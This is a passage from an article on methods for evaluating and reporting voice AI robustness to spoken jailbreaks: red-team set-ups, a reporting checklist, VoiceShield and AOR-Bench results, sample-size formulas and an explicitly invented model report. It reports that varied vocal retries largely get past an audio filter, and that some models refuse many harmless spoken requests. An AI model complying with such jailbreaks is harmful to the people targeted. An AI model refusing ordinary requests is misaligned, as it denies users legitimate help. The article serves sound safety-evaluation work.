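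The claim that a deployed product resists spoken jailbreaks is the hardest to support because it covers the filters around the model, long conversations, phone lines and attackers who change their approach after a refusal. OpenAI's system can check what people say to GPT-Live as they talk, interrupt an answer, play a safety message or end the call. But OpenAI's red team tested GPT-Live with these safeguards off, to test the model's own training. The results probably underestimate how safe the product is, but they can't show by how much. In the last phase of red teaming for GPT-4o, 65 testers used the iPhone app, which is the right set-up for a claim about the product. The GPT-4o system card describes their findings mostly in words and gives no success rate.

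Problems usually start when a team has evidence for one of these claims but announces a stronger one. For example, a company that has tested its model with a single TTS voice may advertise that its assistant is "robust to voice jailbreaks".

### The items of a good report

Each item in the table prevents a particular mistake, and most take only a line or two to report.

| Item | What to state | Mistake it prevents |
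|---|---|---|
| Voice source | Human or synthetic; TTS system, version and voice names | Treating one voice's result as true of all voices |
| Speakers and accents | Number of people, their accents, results for each group | Missing a group for whom the model fails |
| Style of speech | Read, acted or spontaneous | Applying results for scripts to people talking freely |
| Recording path | File, phone line, app or loudspeaker; room, distance, noise; recordings removed | Treating a clean file as a voice in a kitchen |
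| Requests and attempts | Plain requests or jailbreaks; tries per request | Comparing one try with the best of twenty |
| Model | Version, deployment, safeguards switched on, date | Applying an old or different product's score |
| Outcomes | Rates of refusal, misunderstanding and harmful compliance | Counting misheard requests as refusals |
| Controls | Comprehension check; typed version of each request | Blaming the voice for a weakness that typed requests share |
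| Judge | Agreement with people, separately for each label | Reporting a difference smaller than the judge's errors |
| Uncertainty | Intervals that allow for repeated requests and speakers | Reading chance as a real difference |
| Harmless requests | Share refused, in the same voices | Praising a model that refuses nearly everything |

The number of attempts and the type of request can reverse a conclusion. Feng and colleagues tested VoiceShield, a filter that screens audio before it reaches the model. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks that software simply read aloud from 17.6% to 0.4%, and that result alone would make the problem look solved. But when the attacker could try 20 vocal variations of each request, the rate fell only from 45.8% to 44.1%. VoiceShield also raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 30.7%.

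A claim of voice robustness should name the product tested as well as the model, because several products can use the same model. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, developers have been able to build GPT-Live-1 into their own products since September 2026, with custom voices and telephone support. Results from a test of ChatGPT may therefore not apply to a bank's telephone assistant that uses the same voice model.

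GPT-Live-1.1, the next version, shows that this can matter for safety. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, relaying an analysis of the model's system card, reports that the developer version improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories, while the ChatGPT version got significantly worse in four. kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1* lists the four as sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and cruelty. Both accounts are second-hand, but if they are right, whether GPT-Live-1.1 is safer than GPT-Live-1 depends on where someone uses it.

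A claim of voice robustness should also report when the tests were run. Mehr News' *دو قابلیت قدیمی چت جی پی تی بازنشسته میشوند* reports that ChatGPT will lose its Standard and Advanced Voice modes on 11 December 2026, after which nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat a test of them in the app.

Claims about accents are often the vaguest. OpenAI announced that GPT-Live-1.1 understands accents better, but its press material included no accuracy figures for Brazilian Portuguese, according to Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026). Brazil is one of the five largest markets for voice and dictation in ChatGPT. Better understanding would also change the safety results, since fewer answers would be safe only because the model misunderstood the request.

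### Refusing harmless requests

A model can reach a high refusal rate by also refusing harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in a way that requires audio, because each item combines speech that seems harmful on its own with a background that makes it innocent, such as the sounds of an emergency response. The team wrote 50 scenes in six categories, including cooking, sport and games, and took the background sound from videos that Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, made from their scripts. They synthesized ten spoken lines for each scene, which gave 500 recordings, then varied the gender, emotion and speed of the voice to bring the total to 3,000.

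The team used the speech without the background as the harmful version, and calculated two rates and a combined score:

$$O = \frac{\text{harmless items refused}}{\text{harmless items}}, \qquad T = \frac{\text{harmful items refused}}{\text{harmful items}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2\,T\,(1-O)}{T + (1-O)}$$

The score is high only if a model refuses most of the harmful items and few of the harmless ones. The 12 models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the harmless items. The table shows three of these models. The refusal rates for harmful items are calculated from the published scores and rounded.

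| Model | Harmful items refused | Harmless items refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 83% | 17.8% | 82.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% | 66.2% | 48.0 |
| GPT-Audio | 42% | 42.8% | 48.2 |

Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would look equally safe in a test that used only harmful requests, but Gemini refused almost four times as many harmless items. GPT-Audio refused about the same share of harmful and harmless items, as would be expected if the background sound did not affect its refusals.

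Some of these refusals are defensible. Three people checked a tenth of the items and, by majority vote, judged 95.3% of them harmless in context, so roughly one in twenty may not be. Other refusals may be misunderstandings, in which the model fails to recognise the background sound and responds only to the harmful words. Relying on background sound is also risky, because anyone can fake it by playing a recording of a busy kitchen. A report should therefore include ordinary harmless requests as well as items like these.

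The voices in AOR-Bench are synthetic and clear, and a speech recogniser got only 2.64% of the words wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how often models refuse harmless requests from a wide range of human speakers. Such a test would be easier to run than most, because volunteers would have little reason to object to recording harmless requests.

### How many requests a comparison needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers more often to human voices than to synthetic ones. It would like to detect a rise from 10% to 15%, with an 80% chance of finding it if it exists (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each voice type gets its own set of independent requests, the number needed per voice type is

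$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The false alarm rate determines the value 1.96, and the power determines 0.84. Halving the gap that the team wants to detect roughly quadruples the required sample size.

A paired design, in which both voices speak the same requests, usually needs fewer. What matters then is *q*, the share of requests whose outcome changes with the voice:

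$$n \approx \frac{7.84\, q}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

If 6% of requests get a harmful answer only in the human voice and 1% only in the synthetic voice, *q* is 7% and about 220 requests are enough. If the shares are 10% and 5%, *q* is 15% and the team needs about 470. If the answers to the two voices were unrelated, *q* would be 22% and the team would need about 690, so pairing would gain nothing. The team can estimate *q* beforehand with a small pilot. Peng and colleagues' 246 requests would be enough only in the first case.

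Showing that the voices are equivalent also takes a large sample. If both true rates are 10%, a team that uses different requests for each voice type needs about 560 per type for an 80% chance of showing that the human rate is at most 5 points higher than the synthetic rate.

All these figures assume that no speaker or request appears twice within a voice type. If each speaker records 20 requests, and answers to the same speaker have a correlation of 0.05, the clustering formula nearly doubles the number of recordings needed. Published lists of requests are also too short for some designs, so most teams would have to combine several lists, as Peng and colleagues did.

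### A bare claim and a model report

A developer might publish a claim such as "Assistant X refuses 95% of harmful spoken requests." The following report describes the same test, and both the test and the numbers are invented.

> The team tested the 3 September 2026 version of Assistant X from 14 to 18 September, through the developer interface and without the app's filters. They tried 400 plain harmful requests and 400 harmless ones of similar length and vocabulary, once each and without jailbreaks. For synthetic speech, they used eight American and British voices from version 2.1 of TTS system Y and sent the audio files directly to the model. For human speech, 40 people, ten from each of four accent groups, each read three harmful and three harmless requests into their own phone at home. The team removed no recordings. A language model read each typed request and answer and labeled the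 result. Two people checked its labels and agreed with 38 of its 42 "harmful" labels, 48 of 50 refusals and 44 of 50 misunderstandings.

| Test | Requests | Refused | Misunderstood | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, typed | 400 | 384 (96%) | 4 (1%) | 12 (3%) |
| Harmful, synthetic voices | 400 | 352 (88%) | 28 (7%) | 20 (5%) |
| Harmful, synthetic voices, only the requests that people also read | 120 | 106 (88%) | 8 (7%) | 6 (5%) |
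| Harmful, human voices | 120 | 84 (70%) | 26 (22%) | 10 (8%) |
| Harmless, synthetic voices | 400 | 72 (18%) | 24 (6%) | 304 (76%) |
| Harmless, human voices | 120 | 22 (18%) | 26 (22%) | 72 (60%) |

> The 95% interval for the rate of harmful help was 3.3% to 7.6% for these eight synthetic voices. For human voices it was 4.5% to 15%, assuming a correlation of 0.05 between answers to the same speaker. In the paired comparison, eight requests got harmful help in only one kind of voice, six of them in the human voice (*p* = 0.29). The model misunderstood 22 requests in only one kind of voice, 20 of them in the human voice (*p* = 0.0001).

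The 95% in the bare claim is the share of requests in synthetic voices that got no harmful help, including 28 that the model misunderstood. The model refused 88% of the requests in synthetic voices and 70% of those in human voices. It also refused 18% of the harmless requests, which a company choosing an assistant for its customers would want to know.

The human speakers got harmful help slightly more often than the synthetic voices, but the test is too small to show whether the difference is real. The model understood the human speakers much less well, for both harmful and harmless requests. The synthetic voices got harmful help with 5% of the 120 requests that people also read and 5% of the full 400, so the smaller set was not unusually easy or hard for the model.

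The model helped with 3% of the typed harmful requests (12 harmful answers) and 5% of those in synthetic speech (20 harmful answers). Switching to speech may have made the model a little less safe, but these counts are too small to be confident about it. Readers could not make this comparison from a bare claim of voice robustness.

### Whether small teams can afford this

The most reasonable objection is that a university group with one PhD student can't recruit 100 speakers with varied accents, pay human labellers and run every control. If journals or conferences required all of it, small teams might stop testing voice models, leaving only the developers to test their own models.

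Running the models is probably not the main expense. Savoldi and colleagues report that one pass over the public version of RedVox cost about $2 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, $17 for GPT-realtime-2 and $59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Four of the five downloadable models took 66 to 165 hours each on one graphics processor, and the fifth, Phi-4-Multimodal, took three. Judging the answers costs extra. Most items in a good report, such as the TTS version, the number of attempts and the date, cost nothing because the team already knows them.

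Recruiting human speakers takes the most effort, so a team can use synthetic speech for the main test and add a smaller matched subset of human recordings. The synthetic test covers many requests and voices, and the subset shows whether its results seem to hold for people. In the invented example, each speaker reads six requests, which takes well under a minute at RedVox's average of about six seconds per recording. The team still has to find 40 people, get their consent and obtain ethical approval, which could take weeks. It can then reuse the recordings to test the next version of the model, and if the speakers prefer, it can keep the recordings private and publish only the results.

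A team should word its claim to match the limits of the subset. With 120 pairs and *q* at 7%, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7 points, so it could easily miss one of 3 or 4. It would detect a model whose robustness drops sharply on human speech, but it could not show that two low rates are the same. A team could also record more speakers from the groups that the model seems to understand worst. It should then report the groups separately, because a pooled average would no longer describe any real population.

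Teams that can't record people can still publish useful work on synthetic voices, as long as they state in the headline claim, and not only in the limitations section, that the voices were synthetic. The difficulty of recording people is a much weaker objection for the companies that build these models. OpenAI already has recordings from users who agreed to share them, and it used them for GPT-Live. It could publish the number of recordings, the refusal and misunderstanding rates, and the results by accent without releasing anyone's voice.
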